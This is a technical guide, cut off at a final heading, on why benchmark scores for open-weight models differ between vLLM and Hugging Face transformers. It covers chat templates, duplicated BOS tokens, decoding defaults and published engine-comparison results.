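# Evaluating open-weight models with vLLM and Hugging Face transformers: why scores differ between set-ups, and how to control and record it

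## From test question to score: what the serving software decides

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The download is a folder of files, usually from the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for sharing models. Running the model requires an inference engine, which Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, define as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model and generate completions. (The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models.) Pape and colleagues counted 200 such engines in January 2026, 121 of them for self-hosting. The choice of engine matters for testing because the same weights can get measurably different benchmark scores on different engines.

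One option is transformers, a general Python library from the company Hugging Face for training and running models. It contains code for each model architecture, and other engines build on that code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library's maintainers match every new architecture to its original results. That makes transformers a natural reference implementation, the version against which researchers compare the others. But when another engine gives a different answer, the one from transformers may still be wrong.

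vLLM is an engine for serving many requests at once with high throughput and economical use of memory. It loads the same weights as transformers but normally runs them through its own code for the architecture, and vLLM falls back on transformers' model code only where it has none of its own. A comparison of the two engines is therefore usually a comparison of two programs that different people wrote to do the same arithmetic. The line between them is less sharp than the names suggest. An evaluator can make vLLM use transformers' model code, and transformers now includes a server of its own, which Hugging Face recommends for evaluation, experimentation and moderate load.

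An evaluation harness, which is separate from the engine, sends the test questions and scores the answers. One example is EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, which covers more than 60 academic benchmarks and can run a model through either transformers or vLLM.

### One question, step by step

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that people were paid to write. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, and the problem asks how much she makes a day. The dataset includes a short worked solution, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and the target answer, 18.

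The harness first wraps the question in instructions. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, written for the UK AI Security Institute's harness, Inspect, requires step-by-step reasoning and a last line that begins with "ANSWER:". By default, it also adds ten solved problems as examples. The *GSM8K* in EvalScope, another harness, adds four and requires the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The model's task therefore depends on the harness, and on whether the evaluator changed its defaults, before any engine is involved.

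Asking the model to reason first has a large effect on the score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Asking for reasoning also makes the model write a long text before it gives the number that is scored.

The wrapped question is now a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and some text. A chat template, which is a small program, turns the list into one string and adds the markers that separate the turns. By default, the template comes from the model's repository, but an evaluator can substitute another. Some chat models come without a template, and every chat request to them fails unless the evaluator supplies one, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* page.

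A tokenizer, again from the repository, splits the string into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has a number, its token ID. The model receives only these numbers. Two engines have given a model the same question only if their lists of token IDs match.

Next comes the forward pass, in which the engine runs the token IDs through the model's layers. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If z_i is the logit of token i, the model's probability for that token is

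p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the log-probability is the logarithm of p_i. The weights fix what this calculation should give in exact arithmetic. The engine determines the order of the operations, and computers round at every step, so two engines can arrive at slightly different logits.

The engine picks the next token from the logits. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws a token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. If the repository contains a file of recommended settings for this step, generation_config.json, the vLLM server applies it by default. The engine has its own defaults for whatever the file leaves out, and an explicit value in the request from the harness or the evaluator overrides any default. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0, which is greedy decoding, for their basic GSM8K scores.

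The engine appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one. Each choice depends on the tokens before it, so one different token near the start can lead to a completely different solution.

According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a guide to the engine's code as of August 2025, generation stops when the output reaches a length limit, when the model produces its end-of-sequence token or another token that the request lists as a stop, or when a particular string appears in the text. These stop strings often come from the harness, and a badly chosen one can cut off a correct answer. A user reported such a case on the discussion page of a Hugging Face leaderboard, under the title *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*. The harness had ":" among its stop strings, and the model had used a colon to introduce the calculation in a GSM8K answer,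 so the output ended just before the calculation. The leaderboard marked the shortened answer wrong, although the full answer was right. A maintainer replied that the setting came from the original GSM8K task in EleutherAI's harness, which had since changed it, and that the leaderboard lacked the computing power to re-run more than 6,000 models straight away.

Finally, the engine turns the token IDs back into text, and the harness searches the text for the answer, which is 18 for the Janet's ducks question. Inspect Evals scores by exact match on the final answer, while EvalScope extracts and compares numerical values. A correct answer can be marked wrong if it appears outside the part of the text that the harness searches. The harness doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reaches 18 through bad reasoning still gets the mark. The score is the share of questions with a correct final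 answer.

The table shows where each of these choices comes from by default, and which vLLM and server options change it.

| Step | Source of the default | How the evaluator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, worked examples | Harness | Harness options |
| Version of the weights | Model repository (default version) | `--revision` |
| Chat template | Model repository | `--chat-template` |
| Tokenizer | Model repository | `--tokenizer`, `--tokenizer-revision` |
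| Code for the architecture | Engine | `--model-impl` |
| Number format | Model repository, for 16-bit models | `--dtype` |
| Choice of next token | generation_config.json, then the engine | Values in each request, or `--generation-config` |
| Stopping | Model, engine and harness together | Length limit and stop conditions in each request |
| Answer extraction, scoring | Harness | Harness options |

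### How an engine handles many questions at once

An engine generates an answer in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in one forward pass and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it processes only the most recent token at each step. It doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens because the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, use only two stored vectors per earlier token, a key and a value. The engine keeps these vectors in the key-value cache, or KV cache.

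Decode is inefficient for a single request because, as Gordic explains, the hardware has to load all of the model's weights from memory to compute one token. Batching lets one load of the weights serve many requests. In the older form of batching, Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* page explains, a fixed group of requests runs together and the next group waits until the slowest request finishes. Continuous batching replaces each finished request with a waiting one at every step. vLLM works this way, and transformers can too, through the `generate_batch` function described on Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* page. Readers can therefore no longer tell how the requests ran from the statement "We used transformers".

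vLLM joins the requests of a batch into one long sequence and masks it so that each request can draw only on its own tokens. In exact arithmetic, a question's neighbours in the batch would have no influence on its answer. With rounding they can have some.

Prefix caching reuses the KV cache between requests that begin with the same text. Benchmark prompts often share a long opening. For example, the GSM8K prompts in EvalScope average 1,967 characters, mostly worked examples that come before the question. vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and computes a fingerprint for each complete block from its contents and everything before it. If the fingerprint is already in the cache, vLLM skips the calculation for that block. This shortens prefill but not decode. Prefix caching is on by default in the version that Gordic describes, so an evaluator may well be using it without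 choosing to.

### The two ways of using vLLM

In offline use, a Python script calls the engine. The script creates an `LLM` object, which according to vLLM contains the tokenizer, the model and the GPU memory for the KV cache. The script then passes in a list of prompts, and the engine batches them automatically and returns the generated texts once all the prompts are finished.

For online use, `vllm serve` starts a server that accepts HTTP requests in the format of OpenAI's API. This suits harnesses that can send requests to any model at a web address, including commercial models. According to vLLM's *Generative Models* page, the server's Completions API is similar to `LLM.generate`, and its Chat API is similar to `LLM.chat`. Both chat calls apply the chat template, but the other two take the prompt as it stands, so a harness that uses them with a chat model has to do the formatting itself.

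Online and offline runs also differ in when requests arrive. An offline script typically submits every prompt at the start. A server receives requests over time and, after each step, can schedule new ones alongside earlier ones, so the batches can vary between runs of the same questions.

### What is being compared, and how closely it should match

People may compare two scores for different reasons. One is to test the software by running the same model weights on the same questions in two engines. Any difference in score then comes from the engines, their settings or chance. A team that validated a model in transformers and plans to deploy it on vLLM needs this comparison.

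Running two models on the same engine compares the models themselves, since much of the engine's influence cancels out if it affects both alike. It may not, because an engine can have a bug in its code for one model's architecture but not the other's.

Checking your own score against a published one is the hardest case, because everything in the table above may differ at once, and Pape and colleagues found that papers rarely name the software used. If one person runs GSM8K with Inspect's defaults and another with EvalScope's, both will report "GSM8K accuracy", even though they used different prompts and rules for finding the answer in the model's output.

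The strictest standard for matching outputs is identical tokens, which means every output has the same token IDs in the same order. It is the right standard for tracking down a fault in an engine, or when somebody must be able to regenerate a particular answer later. Most benchmark reports don't need a match this close.

A looser standard is that the scores match within statistical error. But two runs with equal scores can still answer many questions differently. Suppose that each run gets 1,200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right, and that they have none of their 119 errors in common. The scores are identical, but the runs disagree on 238 questions, or 18% of the test. The disagreement rate measures this difference as the share of items on which two set-ups give different answers.

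The remaining standard is that a run supports the same conclusion, for example that model A is better than model B, or that a model clears some threshold. Whether the conclusion holds depends on the original margin. A shift of three percentage points can reverse a lead of one point but not a lead of 20. A run can therefore reproduce both models' scores within error and still reverse their order if the scores were nearly equal. Evaluators working from a published score can seldom hope to match the original tokens, because the outputs and settings are usually missing. They do better to check whether the score and the conclusion hold.

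### The benchmarks

Pape and colleagues used four established benchmarks to study differences between engines. Some of these benchmarks are easy for current models, but that does little harm for this purpose.

- GSM8K tests school mathematics. OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* gives 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions, so one test question is worth about 0.08 percentage points. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them.
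- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so that guessing yields 25%. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, it keeps only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. One question is worth half a percentage point.
- LiveCodeBench, in its version 6, tests programming. The metric is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt.
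- SimpleQA Verified tests factual knowledge with short questions. Its metric, F1, combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts.

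## How far the choice of engine moves a score

Pape and colleagues compared benchmark scores across engines while keeping the weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware the same. The largest difference was 16.6 percentage points, most of which came from the default settings of one engine, Ollama. Scores from vLLM and transformers were usually much closer together.

### The experiment

The study compared vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy, llama.cpp and Ollama with transformers, the reference engine, on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Three were standard chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B). The other two, Qwen3 Thinking 30B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (R1 Distill for short), were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

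Every engine used greedy decoding and FP16, a 16-bit number format. The researchers applied the chat templates themselves and gave each engine the finished text, so the engines' own handling of templates couldn't affect the result. Each engine processed one question at a time on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Standard models could generate up to 2,048 tokens per answer and reasoning models up to 32,768.

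Each score is an average over twelve runs with different seeds, the starting values for a program's random numbers. Greedy decoding draws no random numbers, so all twelve runs should in principle give the same answers. The results are for transformers 4.57.0 and vLLM 0.10.2, and other versions may behave differently.

### Where the 16.6 points came from

The largest gap was on GSM8K, where R1 Distill scored 78.47% in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B also scored lower in Ollama, falling from 84.23% to 74.30%. The GSM8K scores of the three Qwen3 models each varied by no more than 0.4 points across all six engines.

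To find the causes, Pape and colleagues ran ablations, changing one feature of an engine at a time and repeating the test. Two of Ollama's defaults had a large effect. Ollama added a BOS token to the start of prompts that already had one from the chat template. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen again. This is a bad setting for arithmetic because a worked solution has to repeat numbers.

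Each change was tested separately against the original Ollama score on GSM8K. Removing the extra BOS token raised Llama's score by 8.34 points and R1 Distill's by 7.35. Turning off the penalty added 1.67 points for Llama and 11.67 for R1 Distill. For Llama, the two gains add up to almost exactly the gap between Ollama and transformers. For R1 Distill, they add up to 19 points, which is more than the gap, so the two faults probably caused some of the same wrong answers.

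LMDeploy also had a BOS problem, but only with R1 Distill. Removing the extra token raised that model's score from 73.54% to 78.24%. After this correction, every engine except Ollama was within 0.23 points of transformers. The headline figure therefore shows how far off a score can be when an evaluator keeps Ollama's defaults, but it overstates how much engines differ once their settings match.

The same corrections had smaller effects on GPQA Diamond. Removing the BOS token in Ollama added 4.55 points for Llama and 2.02 for R1 Distill, while in LMDeploy it left R1 Distill's score unchanged. Turning off Ollama's penalty added 2.02 points for Llama and 1.52 for R1 Distill.

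Neither problem affected Qwen3 4B. Its template doesn't use a BOS token, and its scores stayed the same without the penalty. The defaults therefore distorted the comparison between the two models, even when both ran on the same engine. Qwen3 4B beat R1 Distill on GSM8K by 12 points in transformers and by 29 points in Ollama.

### vLLM against transformers

The table gives the scores, in per cent, for Hugging Face transformers (the reference implementation) and vLLM (the fast server).

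| Model | GSM8K, transformers | GSM8K, vLLM | GPQA, transformers | GPQA, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83 | 90.47 | 35.86 | 34.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 83.85 | 24.75 | 25.76 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.74 | 91.72 | 45.45 | 40.15 |
| R1 Distill | 78.47 | 78.32 | 33.33 | 33.84 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.39 | 94.16 | 71.72 | 69.28 |

On GSM8K, the engines' scores never differed by more than 0.38 points, or five questions out of 1,319. The largest gap on GPQA was 5.3 points, for Qwen3 30B. On LiveCodeBench, R1 Distill solved 20.57% of the problems in transformers and 25.14% in vLLM. Qwen3 4B also scored higher in vLLM (32.33% against 29.71%), but Qwen3 Thinking 30B scored slightly lower (60.33% against 61.71%).

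Part of the reason is that these test sets are small. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 5.3 points are ten or eleven questions. The LiveCodeBench scores that didn't vary between runs are all multiples of 1/175, which suggests a set of 175 problems. If so, R1 Distill's gain of 4.57 points in vLLM is eight problems.

Answer lengths also differed substantially between engines for every model on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, whereas on the other benchmarks the standard models' outputs were usually within 25 tokens of each other in length. A long answer gives two engines more chances to produce different tokens, and a hard question is more likely to have several plausible approaches.

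The length limit may have added to the differences. If a standard model needed close to the limit of 2,048 tokens for a hard question, one engine's answer could fit while another's was cut off. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and testing such models, one model's score on a maths benchmark rose from 0.08% to 93.18% when the limit was raised from eight tokens to 1,024 and nothing else changed. The shorter limit had stopped nearly every response before the answer.

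vLLM's scores also varied between runs. Qwen3 30B's GPQA score had a standard deviation of 1.44 points over the twelve seeds, and that of Qwen3 Thinking 30B had one of 2.56. In transformers, both models got the same GPQA score every time. Two single vLLM runs of the thinking model could therefore easily be three points apart, with no change of engine or settings.

### The differences that remain

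Even when all the defaults match, differences in rounding remain. Pape and colleagues tested three features that affect them.

Prefix caching changes how an engine divides up the prompt, which changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. CUDA graphs save time by letting an engine replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations as a unit. FP16 has so few digits that two tokens can have exactly the same logit. PyTorch, the library underneath transformers, breaks the tie by picking the token with the lowest ID. LMDeploy searches for the highest logit with many parallel threads, so its choice depends on which thread finishes first.

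The next table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took from the score.

| Change | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, R1 Distill | GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA, R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM without prefix caching | +0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| vLLM without CUDA graphs | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.51 | −1.52 |
| llama.cpp without prefix caching | −0.07 | +0.46 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
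| Ollama without prefix caching | −1.06 | −0.47 | +1.01 | +3.54 |
| LMDeploy with PyTorch's tie-breaking | −0.45 | +0.06 | 0.00 | −3.54 |

Turning off one of these features is likely to change a score slightly, but not in a consistent direction. Turning off prefix caching in Ollama lowered both GSM8K scores and raised both GPQA scores. Turning off CUDA graphs in vLLM lowered R1 Distill's GPQA score by 1.52 points but raised Qwen3 4B's by 1.05. Some individual answers changed even where the table shows no change in score.

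The researchers also compared the engines' intermediate results at every layer of the model and found that no single layer caused the difference. Small discrepancies arose throughout the model and grew from layer to layer, occasionally changing which token ranked highest. An evaluator therefore can't remove this kind of difference by fixing a single component.

Pape and colleagues describe their results as a likely lower bound, because a busy server uses more optimisations than their one-at-a-time set-up did. That is plausible for the differences in arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to the 16.6 points, which an evaluator can mostly eliminate by correcting two settings.

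### Counting changed answers

Pape and colleagues also calculated disagreement rates, which include the changes that cancel out in a score. For N questions, where y is an engine's answer and y_ref is the answer from transformers,

D = (1/N) Σ 1(y ≠ y_ref),

where the term 1(y ≠ y_ref) is one if the answers differ and zero if they match. It makes no difference whether either answer is correct.

R1 Distill gave different answers in Ollama and transformers on 361 GSM8K questions (27.37%), and got 219 fewer questions right in Ollama. The disagreement rate can never be smaller than the score gap, because a question answered correctly in only one engine must have two different answers. The other 142 disagreements are either questions the model got wrong in both engines, with different answers, or pairs of gains and losses that cancelled out. Each pair uses two disagreements, so the model got at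 most 71 questions right in Ollama that it got wrong in transformers. It got at least 219 wrong in Ollama that it got right in transformers, so switching to Ollama mostly made its answers worse rather than just changing which questions it got right.

When the disagreement rate is high and the gap is small, the choice of engine mostly affects which questions the model gets right rather than how many. Pape and colleagues found many such cases, especially with reasoning models on GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

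They also recorded where two outputs first differed. Their divergence index, k, is the position of the first token that doesn't match. Dividing it by the length of the longer output gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the outputs are identical:

S = k / max(|y|, |y_ref|).

Here y and y_ref stand for the complete outputs. Reasoning models consistently diverged earlier than standard ones, but on GPQA the output of Llama, a standard model, differed between Ollama and transformers as early as the 12th token. R1 Distill's GPQA answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in transformers.

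Before the outputs split, the engines' calculations were usually close. Over the matching text, the researchers found that the typical error (the root mean square) in the top token's log-probability was below 0.01 for most engines. An error of 0.01 changes the token's probability by about 1%, which can affect the choice of token only when the top two have nearly equal probabilities.

### Other GPUs, batches and temperatures

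The researchers repeated the GSM8K test with R1 Distill and Llama 3.1 8B under three other conditions: on an NVIDIA L40 GPU, with four questions in each batch, and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The largest spread between engines stayed about the same, at 17.2, 16.8 and 16.3 points. This is no surprise, because Ollama was the lowest each time and its defaults were still in place. (Ollama and llama.cpp didn't take part in the batching test, so their original scores stood in.)

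The scores for transformers and vLLM are more informative.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B, transformers | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | R1 Distill, transformers | R1 Distill, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (H100, one at a time, greedy) | 84.23 | 83.85 | 78.47 | 78.32 |
| L40 GPU | 83.93 | 84.08 | 78.01 | 78.54 |
| Batches of four | 84.00 | 84.00 | 78.62 | 78.38 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 82.00 | 81.10 | 78.10 | 76.50 |

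Moving transformers to the other GPU changed its scores by 0.30 and 0.46 points. Replacing transformers with vLLM on the original GPU changed them by 0.38 and 0.15 points. On this benchmark, then, the GPU affected scores about as much as the engine did. vLLM scored slightly lower than transformers on the H100 and slightly higher on the L40, which is further evidence that neither engine inherently scores higher. The gaps are larger at temperature 0.7, but sampling adds noise there. The standard deviation of R1 Distill's score in vLLM was 3.9 points.

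A separate test used JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content. The score is the share of attacks that succeed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2% in every engine. R1 Distill's scores spanned 8.9 points, from 42.9% in Ollama to 51.8% in vLLM, with transformers at 48.9%. The defaults that damaged R1 Distill's arithmetic in Ollama may also have made it worse at carrying out harmful requests, so its low score there doesn't necessarily mean it was safer. Without Ollama, the range is 4.7 points, which still matters to a team that tests a model's safety in one engine and deploys it in another.

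### Why SimpleQA scores varied even in transformers

On GSM8K and GPQA, each model got the same score in all twelve transformers runs, as expected with greedy decoding. On SimpleQA Verified, the scores varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points for Qwen3 4B and 0.20 for Qwen3 Thinking 30B.

The most likely cause is the grading. A simple program can check GSM8K answers, which are numbers, and GPQA answers, which are letters. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions designed for grading by a language model, which compares each answer with the correct one. Pape and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader through OpenAI's own service, where they had no control over the engine.

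GPT-4o-mini isn't fully consistent as a grader. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini judged the same material repeatedly, its verdicts flipped at a rate of 13.3% at temperature 1 and still 2.8% at temperature 0. SimpleQA has 1,000 questions here, so one changed verdict moves the score by roughly 0.1 points, and one or two per run would be enough to produce the variation. The same explanation fits JailbreakBench, which GPT-4o-mini also graded and on which R1 Distill's score in transformers had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

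This is an inference, but an evaluator can easily test it by grading one saved set of answers several times, since any variation in the scores must then come from the grader. Until then, the SimpleQA results are weak evidence about the effect of the engine. The differences between transformers and vLLM were 0.08 points for Qwen3 4B, 0.14 for R1 Distill and 0.28 for Qwen3 Thinking 30B, hardly more than the variation between repeated runs.

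### A second study, with default settings

A second study, from August 2026, examined what happens when users leave more settings at their defaults. It tested three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias, using five frameworks. These were vLLM, Ollama and three ways of using transformers: calling the model directly, through the library's `pipeline` function, and through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

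The researchers ran every combination in four modes: greedy decoding, sampling with the same settings in every framework, only the length limit fixed (at 256 tokens), and everything at its default. For each model and benchmark, they calculated the variance between the frameworks' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the results. The average variance was 0.00074 with greedy decoding, 0.00112 with matched sampling, 0.00118 with only the length limit fixed and 0.00190 with all defaults. The average standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points with greedy decoding and 2.6 with all defaults.

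The study presents 39% (0.00074 divided by 0.00190) as the engine's share of the variation a user sees with default settings. Sampling noise and differing defaults make up the other 61%.

The 39% is a rough figure. The calculation assumes that each mode adds a new source of variation to the last, although the sources can interact. The engine's share also includes effects other than the engine's arithmetic, since the frameworks differed in tokenization and templates, and Ollama used its own converted weights. For Qwen2.5, part of that share probably came from a repetition penalty that transformers applied and vLLM did not. All three models were small, the greedy results came from a single run on one consumer GPU, and the sampling results used five answers per question.

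The effect also varies widely between models, which the average doesn't show. The study compared each combination of framework and mode with calling transformers directly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, 14 of 16 combinations changed the right-or-wrong verdict on more than 5% of questions for Llama, and four of 16 did for Gemma. An evaluator therefore can't use a figure measured on one model as an allowance for another.

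With greedy decoding, calling transformers directly and through `pipeline` gave almost perfect agreement. Both routes run the same underlying code, so this result makes it more credible that the other differences were real rather than noise from the test set-up.

### Choosing an engine

Speed is the main argument for vLLM. Pape and colleagues report that Qwen3 30B generated 12 tokens a second in transformers and 127 in vLLM. If Qwen3 Thinking 30B runs at the same speeds, an answer that uses its full allowance of 32,768 tokens takes about 45 minutes in transformers and just over four in vLLM. Repeated runs of a reasoning model on a few hundred questions may therefore be practical only in vLLM.

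vLLM isn't the fastest choice for every job. *Bench360* (2025), a comparison of engines for running models locally, found that LMDeploy started up quickly and was the most responsive to single requests, while SGLang did best on offline batches with mid-range GPUs such as NVIDIA's L4 and A10. vLLM led on the more powerful A30 and held up best when many users sent requests at once. A harness that sends hundreds of questions to a server in parallel creates much the same load as many users.

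The reasons to use transformers are that it is the reference and that its greedy scores were the same in all twelve runs wherever a program did the grading. It suits small test sets and checks on a sample of vLLM's answers. But R1 Distill solved more LiveCodeBench problems in vLLM, and the results don't show that the lower score from transformers is a better measure of the model.

In tool use, a model asks a program to carry out an action such as a search. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) found that Ollama, llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang didn't all handle the same tool request in the same way, even for the same model. The paper recommends a fixed serving interface for comparing models. To judge a system that people will use, it recommends testing the model and server together, with the options the real system would have, and reporting the whole configuration. A team that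 plans to deploy on vLLM should therefore test on vLLM.

Changing the engine often leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Pape and colleagues ranked their five models on each of the four benchmarks in each of the five engines, and in 19 of the 20 cases the order was the same as in transformers. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where R1 Distill beat Qwen3 4B by 35.86% to 35.35%, a lead of one question, after trailing by five questions in transformers. The models' scores were mostly far apart, so the 19 cases are weak evidence about models with similar scores. When a competing result comes from an unknown engine, the researchers advise rerunning both models on the same engine.

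The researchers found that no engine was best throughout. Four of the six had the best average ranking across the benchmarks for at least one model. There is therefore no sound reason to choose an engine for its scores, but evaluators may be tempted to try all six and publish the highest figure. Qwen3 4B scored 35.86% on GPQA in transformers and 38.89% in llama.cpp, a gain of about three points without any change to the model. Evaluators should therefore choose the engine, and record the choice, before they see any results.

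## Building the same prompt in both engines

Evaluators who leave the chat template to the harness or the engine can get different token IDs for the same question, often without an error message. This can also happen when they apply the template by hand. When Pape and colleagues did so, Ollama and LMDeploy still added an extra BOS token to some of the finished prompts.

### What a chat template does

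Language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Training on a huge body of text produces a base model. Further training on conversations, in which markers separate the messages, turns it into a chat model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers. Mistral's format has a pair of markers around each user message, while Zephyr's has a marker with the role's name before every message. Using different markers from those in a model's training can make it perform drastically worse.

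The template for Llama 3 8B Instruct loops over the messages. For each one, it writes a header containing the role, then the text, then an end-of-turn marker. It puts a BOS token before the first message. If the caller asks for a generation prompt, it ends with a header for the assistant role, after which the model generates its answer.

The question "What is 2+2?" becomes 17 tokens, and only seven of them come from the question.

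| Part of the prompt | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| BOS token | 128000 |
| Header for the user role, ending in two line breaks | 128006, 882, 128007, 271 |
| "What is 2+2?" | 3923, 374, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30 |
| End-of-turn marker | 128009 |
| Header for the assistant role, ending in two line breaks | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 |

An extra space or line break in a harness's prompt can also change the token IDs, because a token can include a space. In the example in Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), SmolLM3's tokenizer turns "Hello world" into the IDs 9906 and 1917, and the second token includes the space before "world".

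Without the generation prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. vLLM's chat endpoint adds the generation prompt by default. In transformers, the `pipeline` function adds it too, but a direct call to `apply_chat_template` needs `add_generation_prompt=True`. Some templates ignore this setting because their format has no assistant header.

The engines also differ when the list of messages ends with an assistant message, such as "The answer is". The pipeline in transformers continues that message, while vLLM's chat endpoint starts a new one unless the request sets `continue_final_message` to true and `add_generation_prompt` to false.

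A base model needs no chat template. It may continue a bare question with more questions, so evaluators usually put worked examples before the question to make an answer the natural continuation. These prompts should go to vLLM's completions endpoint, which takes plain text.

### Which program applies the template

EleutherAI's harness sends plain text by default, even to a chat model. The `--apply_chat_template` option turns on the chat template, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*. If an evaluator uses the option with only one engine, the gap in scores can't be used to compare the engines.

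The option also splits each worked example into a user message with the question and an assistant message with the answer, so five examples put ten messages before the real question. Without the option, the examples and the question form one continuous text. `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` turns off the multi-message layout but keeps the template. When the template is applied, the harness drops the space it normally puts between a question and its answer, because the template handles the spacing. `--system_instruction` sets the system message, which gives the model general instructions.

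Inspect starts from a list of messages. When it uses a vLLM server, the server applies the chat template. When it uses its Hugging Face provider, Inspect applies the template in its own process, using transformers. Switching between the two therefore changes both the engine and the program that builds the prompt.

lm-evaluation-harness scores some multiple-choice tasks, including its version of MMLU, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers rather than having the model generate one. It supports this only on completions endpoints, so it sends a chat model's already formatted prompt to an endpoint meant for plain text. This is a common cause of duplicate BOS tokens.

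### A doubled BOS token, from symptom to fix

Suppose an evaluator runs Llama 3 on GSM8K through vLLM's chat endpoint, then repeats the run by applying the chat template in a script and sending the text to the completions endpoint. The questions and decoding settings are the same, but the second score is several points lower. The answers are fluent and the log contains no errors.

This happens because vLLM's chat and completions endpoints have different defaults for `add_special_tokens`, the request setting that makes the tokenizer add tokens such as BOS. It is off by default on the chat endpoint, where the template normally supplies these tokens, and on for the completions endpoint. The server therefore adds a second BOS token to the script's text, which already begins with one.

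To confirm this, the evaluator can repeat one request on each endpoint with `return_token_ids` set to true, so that the server includes the prompt's token IDs in its response. For "What is 2+2?", the chat endpoint should return 17 IDs beginning 128000, 128006. The faulty request returns 18 IDs beginning 128000, 128000.

Setting `add_special_tokens` to false in the completions request prevents the extra token. The evaluator should then check the IDs again and rerun the whole test, because the extra token was in every prompt. Pape and colleagues found that it can lower a GSM8K score by more than eight points.

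The same fault can occur in transformers if a script calls `apply_chat_template` with `tokenize=False` and then passes the text to the tokenizer. Hugging Face recommends doing both steps in one call with `tokenize=True`, or setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing the text.

This setting should stay on for a base model's plain-text prompt, because no template supplies the BOS token and turning the setting off would leave the prompt without one. A test with Qwen3 wouldn't reveal either mistake, because its template doesn't use a BOS token.

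### Text that the template adds by itself

Many templates add text that the evaluator didn't write. If the messages don't include a system message, Qwen2.5's template inserts one that names the model and its maker and calls the model a helpful assistant. SmolLM3's template also adds a system block to a lone user message. A run that uses the template therefore has a system prompt, while a run with a hand-built prompt may not. The simplest solution is to write a system message and use it in both engines.

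Llama 3.1's template adds a system block with the end date of the model's training data and a "today" date, which defaults to 26 July 2024. Llama 3.2's template uses the computer's clock where it can, so the same question produces different token IDs on different days. Passing a fixed `date_string` to the template prevents this. It goes in the request's `chat_template_kwargs` in vLLM and is an argument to `apply_chat_template` in transformers.

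Template arguments also control whether some models reason before they answer, usually called thinking. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* gives these defaults:

| Model | Thinking by default | Argument that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | On | `enable_thinking=False` |
| Holo2 | On | `thinking=False` |
| Gemma 4 | Off | `enable_thinking=True` |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | `thinking=True` |
| IBM Granite 3.2 | Off | `thinking=True` |

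The names are easy to confuse, and the same page also lists Granite 3.2 among the models that need `enable_thinking`. A wrong name may do nothing and raise no error, so it's safer to check the finished prompt. In the Qwen3 family, turning thinking off adds an easily visible empty reasoning block to the prompt.

The server option `--default-chat-template-kwargs` sets default chat-template arguments for every request, but values in a request override them. The request setting `reasoning_effort` can also change the prompt, because vLLM turns `enable_thinking` on for "low", "medium" or "high" and off for "none", unless `enable_thinking` is set explicitly. A harness that sends `reasoning_effort` to vLLM but not to transformers could therefore run the same model with thinking on in one engine and off in the other.

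### When the template or tokenizer changes

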